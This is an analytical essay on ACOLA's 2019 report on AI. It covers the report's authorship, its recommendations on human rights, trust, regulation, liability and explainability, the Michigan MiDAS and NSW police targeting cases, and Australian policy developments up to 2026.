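# ACOLA's 2019 report on artificial intelligence: its recommendations on ethics, regulation and governance

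## The report, its authors and what it was asked to do

*The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (2019), by Walsh, Levy and colleagues, is a 233-page report on what artificial intelligence (AI) might mean for Australia and New Zealand and how governments could respond. The Australian Government's National Science and Technology Council and Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, commissioned the report, and the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) published it in July 2019. Much of the text is about industries, jobs, education and data. A smaller part covers ethics, human rights, law and accountability. Its three main proposals are to base AI policy on human rights and public trust, apply existing law before writing new law, and set up an independently led AI body.

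ACOLA is a not-for-profit company through which Australia's four learned academies (science, humanities, social sciences, and technology and engineering) work together. According to ACOLA's *Annual Report* for 2019, the Department of Education paid its core operating costs, and separate grants paid for individual studies. The AI report was the fourth in a series called Horizon Scanning, after studies of energy storage, precision medicine and synthetic biology. The Australian Research Council, the Prime Minister's department and the department responsible for industry and science funded the report. ACOLA runs the series with the Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences and New Zealand's Royal Society Te Apārangi.

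### Authors and method

A seven-member "expert working group" wrote the report. Its chairs were Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, and Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford. The other members were Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist at the Australian National University; Anthony Elliott, a sociologist at the University of South Australia; James Maclaurin, a philosopher at the University of Otago in New Zealand; Iven Mareels, an engineer who ran IBM's research laboratory in Australia; and Fiona Wood, a burns surgeon. Bell was also a vice president of Intel, so both she and Mareels held senior posts at technology companies. Judging by their biographies, none of the seven was a lawyer.

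The group relied on input papers for the law, as it did for most other subjects. ACOLA invited specialists to write on single topics and received at least sixty papers, on subjects ranging from mining to Indigenous data sovereignty. Google Australia supplied one on employment, and the bank Westpac supplied one on financial technology. Some members of the group also wrote papers, including Levy, who wrote on fake news. The group and ACOLA's staff then merged the papers into chapters, and met the project's advisers in Melbourne on 24 August 2018 to consolidate the material.

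Under ACOLA's standard process, described in its annual report, a study's sponsors attend this synthesis workshop, which produces the key findings. ACOLA describes their involvement as vital but carefully managed, to protect its independence. Finkel took part in the workshops for the AI study, as did Edward Santow, the Human Rights Commissioner, and Adrian Turner of Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO. It is hard to know how much difference their participation made. The key findings mention one government programme by name, and favourably: a pilot visa scheme for skilled migrants.

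A three-person panel then reviewed the draft: Nikola Kasabov, who works on neural computing; Russell Lansbury, a scholar of employment relations; and Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. ACOLA did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Its reviewers do not see the final version before release, and its board has the final say.

Chapter 5, on regulation, draws on several input papers. Olivia Erdélyi wrote the one on AI regulation and, with Gábor Erdélyi, another on liability. Nick Abrahams and Monique Azzopardi of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright covered the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that has restricted some fully automated decisions since 2018. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, wrote on legal and ethical issues. Gary Lea wrote on liability and on appeals against algorithmic decisions,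 and Anne Matthew, Michael Guihot and Nic Suzor also wrote on appeals. Joy Liddicoat and Vanessa Blackwood covered privacy and surveillance. The Australian Human Rights Commission, a statutory agency, wrote the paper on human rights.

A commercial law firm and a human rights agency start from different positions, and the report leaves the resulting inconsistencies unresolved. It states on page 137 that AI-powered decisions "are not capable of explanation or review", but on page 151, in a passage about appeals, it states that the difficulty of tracing how an algorithm reached its decision "will not long remain a barrier". A sentence from chapter 5 is therefore weaker evidence of what ACOLA as a whole recommended than a sentence from the key findings, which went through the synthesis workshop.

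### Aims and key findings

ACOLA asked the working group to examine how AI might change different sectors of the economy; to examine the ethical, legal and social frameworks that broad uptake of AI would need; and to assess what education, skills and infrastructure Australia would require. Only the second aim is about governance, and its wording implies that uptake is the goal and that ethics and law are there to "enable and support" it.

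The six key findings, each with a page or so of bullet points under it, carry the recommendations. In brief:

1. AI offers major benefits and presents potentially significant global risks, so its development needs steering towards prosperity, less inequity and "continued betterment".
2. Consultation with the public is essential, because people will accept and use AI only if they trust it.
3. Safe development depends on strong governance and on a regulatory system that responds to change and still encourages innovation.
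4. AI runs on data, so the country needs secure and accessible digital infrastructure, particularly for rural and remote areas.
5. AI calls for skills from the humanities and social sciences as well as from science and engineering, and therefore for education from early childhood through working life and a supportive immigration policy.
6. An independently led AI body would bring government, academia and business together, provide leadership, take part in international initiatives and develop ethical frameworks.

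The report covers governance in detail in chapter 4 (human rights, access, public information and privacy), chapter 5 (regulation, liability and the proposed body) and section 7.4 (trust), a short passage in a chapter about data. Chapters 4 and 5 together take up 58 pages, about a quarter of the report.

ACOLA's advice is not binding, and most of it is phrased softly. An independent body "could be established or tasked" to lead. Australia and New Zealand "could consider" following the European Union on a legal right to explanation. "Consideration should be given" to many other matters. ACOLA sometimes used firmer verbs, but usually without specifying who should act, as when it wrote that the protection of human rights and fairness "must be built in from the outset". Among the exceptions is key finding 5, where ACOLA said that governments should commit to long-term programmes for workers.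 The soft wording makes it difficult to say later whether Australia followed the report, since a government that considered a proposal and dropped it would often have done what ACOLA asked.

### Australia in mid-2019 and the national framework

An appendix on Australia's position lists the country's national AI plan as "None yet released". The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had all released one. Australia had a digital economy strategy from December 2018, and the 2018–19 budget provided A$29.9 million over four years for work that included an AI roadmap, a standards framework and an ethics framework. The ethics framework was still a discussion paper, which CSIRO and the industry department had developed in April 2019 and put out for consultation. The Human Rights Commission was in the second year of a three-year project on human rights and technology.

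Australia was stronger in AI research than in AI policy or business. Walsh and colleagues cite rankings that put it seventh in the world for the citation impact of its AI papers. They also cite a count of 27 AI start-ups in Australia, compared with almost 1,400 in the United States. In a survey of large organisations in seven countries, the Australian ones were the least likely to have plans to deploy AI.

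Elliott said in a statement from the University of South Australia (2019) that Australia had come to such a review "quite late" and that most advanced countries had already finished theirs. He named the inquiry by a House of Lords committee in Britain as the benchmark.

The working group's answer to the missing plan was a national framework. (The terms wobble: the summary has "a clear national framework or strategy", while key finding 1 has a strategy with a separate implementation framework beside it.) The framework would examine the ethical, legal and social risks of AI, identify areas of opportunity, and learn from what other countries had tried. Its five suggested actions appear twice, in the summary and at the end of chapter 5:

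1. Education that gives the public a basic understanding of AI.
2. Guidelines on buying AI, especially for the public sector and for small and medium enterprises, so that buyers know how a system will interact with the people around it and with the law.
3. Better governance and regulation of AI and of "cyber-physical systems" (computer systems that sense and act on the physical world, such as driverless cars), working "through existing arbiters and institutions".
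4. Design and development requirements that draw on several disciplines and aim at positive social effects.
5. Investment in basic AI science, in research that turns it into products and services, and in skills.

Procurement is probably the most practical item, since a government can change its own buying rules without passing a law. The third action is the most relevant to the later argument about regulation, because its last phrase refers the work to regulators and courts that Australia already had. The version of the list that the University of South Australia gave to the press omits that phrase. None of the five actions has a cost, a date or a responsible minister attached. The proposed AI body could lead on all of them, but it was also only a suggestion.

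The gap closed slowly. In November 2019 CSIRO released the roadmap it had developed for the government. Its announcement, *AI for health infrastructure and natural resources key to Australia's future prosperity* (2019), is mostly about productivity, jobs and quality of life. The Australian Government followed with a national plan, *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), which has a section on implementing that year's budget measures. ACOLA's framework had no comparable section.

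### Launch, reception and extreme risk

Finkel launched the report at the end of July 2019. In ACOLA's press release, *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age* (2019), he asked, "What kind of society do we want to be?", a question he would go on to repeat. Walsh wanted Australia to set a global example of responsible adoption. Elliott told the press that a national summit on AI was "urgently needed", which is stronger than the wording of the report he co-wrote. Under key finding 1, a summit "could be used" to identify goals and limits.

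Early responses to the report were favourable but did not examine it very closely. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences (AAHMS), which had a fellow in the working group, highlighted the national strategy and the independent body in *ACOLA calls for action to harness the opportunities of AI* (2019). *New report asks what kind of relationship Australians want with AI* (Cranenburgh, 2019), an article in Engineers Australia's magazine, gave about half its space to Walsh's campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. A year later, in *AI*, a keynote at an event ACOLA co-hosted, Finkel (2020) called the report "the best of its kind that I've seen", but he had commissioned it, so his praise has little value as an independent judgement.

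The New Daily ran the headline *Artificial Intelligence has mind-boggling potential, but the global risks are profound*, and its article listed mass unemployment, rampant cyber crime and AI-enabled weapons as dangers. Key finding 1 of the report gives "technological unemployment and the use of lethal autonomous weapons" as examples of global risks, but does not include cyber crime. The working group had left cybersecurity largely out of scope because other government programmes dealt with it.

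Box 23, in chapter 5, covers the threat of human extinction in three sentences. Walsh and colleagues accept that most commentators see some degree of threat to human existence from uncontrolled "super AI", mention attempts to design morality into machines as one response, and then set the matter aside as "well beyond the timeframe of this report". That reason is slightly odd, because the introduction sets no formal timeframe. It only loosely defines the short term as within five years, the medium term as about ten to fifteen, and the long term as anything over twenty, with no upper limit. A passage on the GDPR a few pages after the box also mentions fears of robots "taking over", and suggests that these fears may come more from science fiction than from reality.

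The working group limited the report to narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one kind of task. It excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match the full breadth of human ability, because it thought efforts to build them might never succeed and would probably take "many decades or even centuries" if they did. The introduction illustrates the limits of narrow AI with AlphaZero, a program that played chess and Go better than any human but could not learn poker, translate English into Mandarin or read an x-ray.

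That was a fair description of 2019, but the series was meant to provide a basis for policy over the coming decade, and the description was soon out of date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well within the period the report called the short term, and could translate, write software and discuss the law in a single conversation. By October 2026 the Australian Parliament had a joint committee on AI that was taking evidence from American AI executives. Brookes (2026) recounts in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that Walsh had complained in print that the committee's members should have asked harder questions, and that the deputy chair demanded to know why he had not supplied any.

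## Human rights, ethical principles and public trust

Section 4.2 of the report starts from existing human rights law. Two 1966 treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, turned most of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding obligations, and Australia has ratified both. These texts rarely mention particular technologies, and Walsh and colleagues think they have worked well as new technologies emerged. On this view, governments need to work out how existing rights apply to AI rather than invent new ones.

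The working group discusses eight rights and, for nearly all of them, describes how AI could help and how it could do harm.

| Right | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and freedom from discrimination | Textio, a program that removes gendered wording from job descriptions; one client raised the share of women among its hires from 10 to 57 per cent in two years | Job advertisements that older people never see; screening that excludes applicants with mental illness |
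| Equality before the law | Tools that reduce bias in bail and sentencing | COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use for those decisions, if it repeats or worsens bias |
| Privacy | Assistive devices that reduce the need for intrusive human care | Facial recognition and other surveillance |
| Freedom of expression | None given | Manipulated newsfeeds, advertising and search results |
| Benefit from scientific progress | Speech-to-text for people with disability | Products that people with disability cannot use; women's poorer access to phones and the internet |
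| Life | Drones that carry medical supplies; better diagnosis | Drones as autonomous weapons |
| Work | A robotics industry with almost 50,000 employees | Automation that could displace an estimated 3.5 million Australian workers |
| Security | More efficient government decisions | False accusations of benefit fraud; autonomous weapons |

Most of the benefits listed are welcome outcomes that nobody has a clear duty to provide, such as the medical drones. Most of the harms are things that a government or a company does to a person, which human rights law is meant to address. Facial recognition, for example, can help to identify victims of child sex trafficking, but the working group counts six rights besides privacy that its misuse threatens, including peaceful assembly, freedom of movement and protection from arbitrary arrest. A list of rights is useful here because a privacy law on its own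 would miss most of these threats.

### Michigan's fraud detection system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to pay benefits to eligible people and to detect fraud. The agency wanted more accurate data and lower running costs. It was also short of money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, explains that in 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and that the state's auditor found it had collected no fraud penalties for over three years. Walsh and colleagues report that in 22 months of operation MiDAS had a 93 per cent error rate when it tried to identify fraud without human review. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people, who faced fines of US$10,000 to US$50,000.

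The 93 per cent is the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, not of all benefit decisions, and it came from an initial state review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency later finished a fuller review of 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people and reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. So by 2019 the error rate ACOLA gave was slightly high, and its count of victims was much too low. Carr puts the number of victims at about 40,000.

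The state garnished wages and seized tax refunds, and some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. When they challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that Michigan later acknowledged that it had imposed the fines automatically and that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed to settle in October 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes the settlement as "fair compensation". The court approved the $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs in January 2024.

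Walsh and colleagues introduce MiDAS as an example of what the limitations of AI, "especially algorithmic bias", can do to vulnerable people. Bias is probably the wrong diagnosis. Michigan took money from people without evidence and without a human check, and that would have violated their rights just as much if clerks had done it by hand. (Australia had an automated welfare-debt scheme of its own, Robodebt, to which the report gives only a passing mention.)

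### The New South Wales targeting plan

The Australian case is the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, which the New South Wales Police introduced in 2000 to deter repeat offenders. Walsh and colleagues call it a risk assessment tool and use it to show how such tools can produce algorithmic bias. They cite a 2017 study by Vicki Sentas and Camila Pandolfini for the Youth Justice Coalition, which found that police disproportionately targeted young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

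The plan was more a policing policy than an algorithm. According to the *Operation Tepito Final Report* (2023) by the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, the state's police watchdog, local commands selected people they suspected of repeat offending, then monitored them, stopped and searched them, visited their homes and checked their compliance with bail. Police also used a risk assessment tool, and one of the Commission's concerns was that they were applying a tool meant for adults to children. But police could list people from any of the four risk categories, according to Mondaq's *NSW Police to discontinue use of Suspect Target Management Plans (STMPs)* (2023), so the score did not determine who was listed. Police had no legal duty to tell people they were on the list, and those people had no basis on which to challenge it.

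NSW Police dispute the 2017 study, which they call "limited and biased" because it used a small number of anonymous cases, some of them only suspected to involve the plan. But the Commission did its own analysis, using police records on all 429 young people whom police had placed on the plan in the two years to August 2018. In January 2020 it concluded that the patterns of targeting appeared to have led to "unreasonable, unjust, and oppressive" interactions, and it asked police to consider how to reduce the over-representation of young Aboriginal people. A revised plan did not properly address the concerns. Police stopped using the plan on under-18s in October 2023 and said they would end it for adults by that December.

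ACOLA correctly identified who was harmed but was mostly wrong about how the harm came about. This error supports its main argument, because if neither of its two leading cases depended on anything new about AI, old rights such as the right to a fair hearing are a reasonable place to start.

### The gap in Australian law

A human rights treaty has full legal effect in Australia only when the relevant parliament writes its provisions into domestic law, and Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened for only some of Australia's obligations. Federal law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, and the Privacy Act 1988 mainly protects personal information. At the time, only Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory had statutory bills of rights in operation. Queensland had passed one in February 2019, but it did not take full effect until January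 2020. The Australian Human Rights Commission can conciliate complaints, and United Nations bodies can investigate, but the UN bodies' findings are generally unenforceable.

According to the report's executive summary, existing human rights frameworks, together with data and privacy regulation, offer "ample scope" to govern much of AI. But if a faulty program cut off the benefits of someone in Sydney, that person generally could not enforce the treaty right to social security in an Australian court and would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

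The remedies in section 4.2 are codes of practice, guidelines, accreditation schemes and an independent body. Walsh and colleagues also mention the Department of Home Affairs' "golden rule", under which a human must make any adverse decision, such as a visa refusal. They do not propose a federal human rights act, which would be the most direct way to close the gap they describe. The federal Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended one in May 2024, but the government had not introduced a bill by the May 2025 election.

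Section 4.2 also contains two legal slips, which is surprising given that the Human Rights Commission supplied an input paper. It places the right to benefit from scientific progress in article 15 of the covenant on civil and political rights, but the right is in article 15 of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. It also discusses unemployment benefits and lethal autonomous weapons under one heading, "the right to security", although social security and physical security are separate rights in separate covenants. The distinction matters because a state must respect civil and political rights immediately but may realise economic and social rights progressively, as its resources allow.

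### Ethics codes and the Toronto Declaration

By 2019 companies, professional bodies and governments had published many sets of principles for AI. Google issued its own in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work for the Pentagon on interpreting drone video. In section 5.1 Walsh and colleagues pick out five common features of these initiatives:

1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
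2. It should be fair and intelligible.
3. Its users should uphold the data and privacy rights of individuals and communities.
4. It should be available to everyone, along with the education that people need to benefit equally.
5. It should never be able to act autonomously to hurt, destroy or deceive humans.

The list closely follows the five principles that a House of Lords committee proposed for a British AI code in April 2018, so it is weaker evidence of a consensus than it appears. None of the five principles covers what should happen when someone breaks them.

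Human rights groups had already raised that problem in the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now prepared and launched in May 2018. In ACOLA's paraphrase, ethics "cannot replace" universal, binding and actionable human rights law. The preamble in Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) is worded less strongly. Its drafters want to "underline the centrality" of that law and offer it as a grounding for ethical frameworks. A company can rewrite its own ethics code, but rights law, the drafters reason, has settled definitions (of discrimination, for instance), places duties on states and requires that victims can obtain a remedy.

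The objection is somewhat weaker in Australia, where rights law is "actionable" only as far as parliaments have enacted it. An unenacted treaty right might be about as little use to an Australian in court as a company's ethics code. That is a reason to enact the right rather than rely on the code.

Walsh and colleagues agree with the Declaration in principle. They describe a human rights approach as "similar, but not identical" to an ethical one and combine the two by taking the content from human rights, using an ethical framework to apply it to new technology, and holding a human accountable for any decision that affects someone's rights. The key findings, however, place more emphasis on ethics. Protecting human rights "may involve" extending legal liability or establishing ethical standards, and the proposed AI body would develop "appropriate ethical frameworks".

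### What trust means and what builds it

Section 7.4 takes its definition of trust from research on organisations. Trusting another party means being willing to be vulnerable to it, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. With AI, people can trust the technology, the provider, both or neither. Someone might trust a voice assistant to understand a request but not trust the company with the recording.

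Walsh and colleagues list four things that users of automation care about. The first is performance, which includes safety and data security. The second is process, meaning whether the system is usable and whether people can try it out. The third is purpose, meaning why the developer made the system and whether it benefits users. The fourth is design, where "humanised" technology and a feeling of control both help. People also trust a firm more if they already know it, and they want explanations, particularly of why one thing happened instead of another.

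Some of these factors, such as reliability and data security, are reasons to trust a system. Others, such as a friendly voice, a familiar brand or a design that makes users *feel* in control, can make people trust a product that does not deserve it. The working group does not separate the two, and it largely omits the danger of over-trust. It writes that a lack of trust can lead to "misuse or disuse" of automation, citing the engineering researchers Lee and See. In their work, disuse comes from too little trust, but misuse comes from too much, when people rely on a machine beyond its abilities.

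In Section 4.4, Walsh and colleagues recommend deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a contested subject and settle on shared values and acceptable trade-offs. Western Australia used this method to develop policy on biobanks, which store human tissue and data for research. For AI, Walsh and colleagues want the process to include people often left out of public debate, such as people with disability and cultural minorities.

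The report's wording mostly suggests that its aim is to speed up adoption rather than to deserve trust. It calls trust critical "to enable acceptance and uptake" (key finding 2) and justifies consultation as "likely to foster greater public support". That is an odd assumption about deliberation, since citizens who deliberate properly might decide against a technology. Two months before the report came out, ACOLA's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science consultation* (2019) described trust as "not an optional add-on, but integral to the technology's adoption". The submission endorsed the eight principles in the government's draft ethics framework and did not mention human rights.

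Some evidence points the other way. Walsh and colleagues warn in section 7.4 against "unfounded" barriers to use, which implies that some barriers are well founded, and in chapter 4 they treat rights as worth protecting whatever their effect on uptake. The strongest evidence is in their discussion of nudges, which are changes to how people meet a choice or a message, meant to steer them without compulsion, such as having people from across the political spectrum deliver the same message. They warn that the public may see measures to increase trust in AI as untrustworthy, so these measures must be transparent and sensitive to public attitudes. By that standard, a government that consults people mainly to get them to accept AI would have to say so, and might lose their trust as a result. Even here, though, the concern is how the measures will look, whereas an organisation that wanted to deserve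 trust would start with whether its systems worked and whether people could challenge them.

### An ethical certificate and a privacy label

Key finding 3 suggests an ethical certificate and a privacy labelling system for low-risk consumer technology, such as smartphones and home assistants. Experts, consumer groups and industry would maintain the system, and an independent auditor would review it.

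The certificate appears to come from Finkel, who proposed a "Turing Certificate", named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing, in *What will it take for you to trust artificial intelligence?* (2018). He recalled that medical-grade practices had given his company's other products a commercial edge. CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI* describes a scheme in which companies would apply and independent auditors would check their products, business processes and continuing compliance. Companies that passed could display a stamp, and consumers and governments could then reward ethical firms by buying from them. Finkel wanted both the organisation and the product certified, which matches the distinction between trust in a provider and trust in a technology.

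The working group gives less detail, especially about the label, but a label would have been useful. In 2016, privacy regulators from around the world examined internet-connected devices and found that 71 per cent lacked a privacy policy that adequately explained how they handled personal information. Both schemes are limited by their scope. A certificate for low-risk products does nothing in the cases the report uses to show why rights matter. A shopper can choose another speaker, but people claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan could not choose another agency, and a teenager in Sydney could not opt out of a police list.

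### Principles and public opinion since 2019

The draft ACOLA had endorsed was Data61's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework* (2019). The Australian Government published the final version, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), on 7 November. Its eight principles are human, societal and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. Under the second, AI systems should respect human rights, though the accompanying text permits interference with certain rights where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". Contestability and accountability go beyond ACOLA's five common features. They call for a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects someone and for identifiable people who answer for its outcomes, both of which would have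 improved MiDAS.

All eight principles were voluntary. Microsoft, Telstra, two large banks and the software company Flamingo AI agreed to test them, according to Global Government Forum's *Businesses to trial Australian government's AI principles* (2019). Paul Shetler, who had run the government's Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus that the exercise was public relations and would not change what companies did. In October 2025 the government published simpler industry guidance with six practices. Its page on the eight principles now describes them in the past tense.

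Few Australians trust AI companies. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, released its latest three-yearly survey on 28 May 2026. Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026) reports that 4 per cent of the 1,511 respondents felt they could trust AI firms. Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026) notes that trust was slightly lower for social media, at 3 per cent, and highest for health services and federal agencies. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents were more concerned about privacy than five years earlier, compared with 69 per cent in the 2017 survey that ACOLA cited.

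The 4 per cent figure measures trust in providers. On AI in general, Information Age's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI* reports that 30 per cent of Australians in a global study thought the benefits outweighed the risks. An Ipsos survey in ACOLA's appendix found mostly positive or neutral attitudes in 2018, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to prove that attitudes worsened.

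The newer surveys also covered what would help. OAIC's *Digital technologies* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of respondents consider strict privacy rules essential before an organisation uses AI to make a decision that might affect them, up from 69 per cent in 2023, and that 70 per cent want a right to ask how AI decisions are made. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin 2026) reports that 70 per cent of more than 2,300 people surveyed by the Tech Policy Design Institute said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. In the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), 69 per cent chose strict rules over minimal ones, but only when the survey removed the most popular answer, a balance between safety and innovation. Minderoo is campaigning for AI safety, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they will do. With those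 cautions, the answers fit key finding 3, which emphasises regulation as a way to build trust, better than key finding 2, which puts more weight on communication and education.

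## Existing law, new rules and accountability for automated decisions

In the executive summary, Walsh and colleagues claim "ample scope" for existing law and conclude that governments should modify it "only where necessary". This is plausible because much of the relevant law is technology-neutral, meaning it regulates conduct or outcomes whatever tools people use. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's race breaks the Racial Discrimination Act whether a manager or a program makes the decision.

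Other parts of the report call for much larger changes. In key finding 3, Walsh and colleagues warn of gaps in the rules on automated decision-making and expect "greater regulation" of AI within industry sectors. They also ask whether the regulators of companies, competition and banking need more power and resources. They want internationally coordinated rules, perhaps through a new intergovernmental organisation that Australia or New Zealand could host. They write in chapter 5 that privacy laws "have stood the test of time", but in chapter 6 that the same laws "will need to be reconsidered". One reason is that the laws treat information as either personal or not, although anyone who combines enough anonymous datasets can often identify the people in them.

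Under most of these proposals, a government first applies existing law, then looks for gaps and fills them, mainly through regulators who already know each industry. The report's best example is banking, where regulators tightened the rules on banks' risk models after the global financial crisis and could now adapt those rules to machine learning. The international organisation fits this approach less well because it would be a new institution rather than a modification of an existing one.

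The bigger difficulty is that "only where necessary" means very little until someone has surveyed the gaps. The report describes that work as essential in key finding 3 but does not do it. A government could therefore claim to be following ACOLA's advice whether it wanted to pass an AI act or no new law at all.

### Reasons and foreseeable harm

When a council refuses a building permit, the applicant can usually seek a review, but without the council's reasons she cannot show that the decision rested on a wrong or irrelevant fact. Older software followed written rules that an official could look up, whereas a system that has learned from a vast dataset may have no comparable rules to consult. If the data were flawed, the decision may be wrong, and the person it affects has no way to find out.

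Under fault-based liability, a defendant has to compensate victims only for harm it could have foreseen. If even the designer of a "black box" system cannot predict what it will do, perhaps nobody is at fault and the victim bears the loss. Walsh and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have to replace the foreseeability test altogether for AI.

That probably goes too far. Australian courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A hospital that installs a diagnostic program can foresee that it will misdiagnose some patients, even if it cannot predict which ones. The working group partly concedes this when it writes that machine reasoning "always implies a certain probability of error". A claimant may find it harder to prove which firm was careless, because several firms often supply the parts of one system.

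What anyone can foresee also depends on what "transparent" means. The report takes three meanings from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton:

1. Simulatability: a person can hold the whole model in mind at once.
2. Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
3. Algorithmic transparency: a person fully understands the learning algorithm itself.

A scorecard with five questions meets the first test. A model with thousands of clearly labelled inputs might meet the second but could not meet the first. All three tests concern understanding a system before it acts. Walsh and colleagues distinguish them from explanation after the event, when someone works out why a system produced a particular result without retracing every step. This later explanation will often be enough for a person challenging a decision.

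The working group cites an experiment by Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues to show that machines go wrong in ways people do not expect. The researchers trained a program on ten pictures of wolves, all with snow in the background, and ten of huskies, all without snow. The program learned to look for snow, so it labelled huskies in snow as wolves. But Ribeiro's team had planted the fault deliberately, to test a method of explaining single predictions from a black box. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the program before they saw the explanations, and only three did afterwards.

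The report also claims that "there is always a trade-off" between performance and transparency. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had disputed this in a journal article two months earlier. She argued that simple models often do just as well when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and number of previous convictions. Bail and benefit decisions mostly use data of that kind. If Rudin is right, a government agency has little excuse for buying a system it cannot explain.

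The report makes two conflicting claims, that AI decisions cannot be explained and that their opacity will soon fade, and both are too sweeping. Section 3.5.3 gives a more useful account, from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. An algorithm may be opaque because an institution keeps it secret, because most people lack the training to read it, or because of its scale and complexity. Only scale and complexity are technical limits, and Parliament could deal with secrecy by passing a law.

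### Who pays for the harm

The working group advises against early legislation on liability. It wants precise and universally accepted definitions, in both law and AI research, before anyone drafts concrete proposals. This condition is odd because the group itself notes in the introduction that AI researchers have no agreed definition of AI, and a technology-neutral law would not need one.

In the meantime, designers, manufacturers, distributors and users should not be able to escape responsibility by saying "the robot did it". Walsh and colleagues compare AI with children and dangerous animals, whose behaviour the law can hold somebody else responsible for. The principle is sound but incomplete, because it makes all four groups answerable without giving courts a way to divide the loss among them.

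ACOLA's report mentions New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation as a possible model. It pays people for personal injuries regardless of fault, so they don't have to prove that the harm was foreseeable. A similar scheme would help someone hit by a driverless car, but not someone wrongly refused a loan by a program. New Zealanders also give up the right to sue for compensatory damages over injuries the scheme covers, so a version for AI might reduce the pressure on manufacturers to be careful.

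The proposals on consumer law are the most concrete. Under Australian consumer law, a manufacturer is liable for safety defects in its goods, and the working group expects this to cover AI built into a car. State sale-of-goods laws often do not count software on its own as goods, and the legal position of AI that runs in the cloud is unclear. The group proposes to clarify these categories, redefine "acceptable quality" and narrow the "state of the art" defence, which excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the goods. That defence could excuse almost any defect in systems whose faults are hard to find in advance.

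Small amendments like these are what "only where necessary" should mean, but they are also legislation on AI liability, which the same chapter advises against for now. The road rules have a similar gap because they assume a driver. If a fully autonomous car stopped in an intersection because it could not identify a hazard, the police might have nobody to charge with obstruction.

### Challenging a decision

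For people who want to contest an automated decision, Walsh and colleagues propose four things:

1. Notice that an algorithm was involved.
2. A basic explanation of how it works and which factors it considered.
3. Internal challenge or review by a human.
4. A clear and simple path of appeal, preferably in a standard form across the public and private sectors.

Their model for appeals against automated decisions is section 495A of the Migration Act, which they say lets people challenge a computer's decision in the same way as a minister's. They advise against a new central authority for these appeals because it would soon have to act as "a ministry for a wide variety of departments".

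The working group draws on Article 22 of the GDPR for human review. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. The group reasons that if Australian regulators also required human involvement, they would not need radically new ways to challenge algorithms, because a human would have made the decision and the program would have been one input among several. This depends on the human considering each case, and an official who has to deal with hundreds of recommendations a day may approve them without doing so. The group admits that it does not know how effective the European rule will be.

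The working group also suggests that Australia and New Zealand could "go further than the EU" in enforcing a legal right to explanation. It makes this suggestion in a passage about search engines and social media, and does not explain there what going further would involve.

In 2019, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The phrase "right to explanation" had spread after a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a specific decision only in Recital 71, which is in the non-binding preamble. On their reading, the binding articles entitled people only to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and they argued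 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. Walsh and colleagues list the explanation in Recital 71 among people's rights and do not mention that its legal force was disputed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or court, which would weigh the claim against her right to an explanation.

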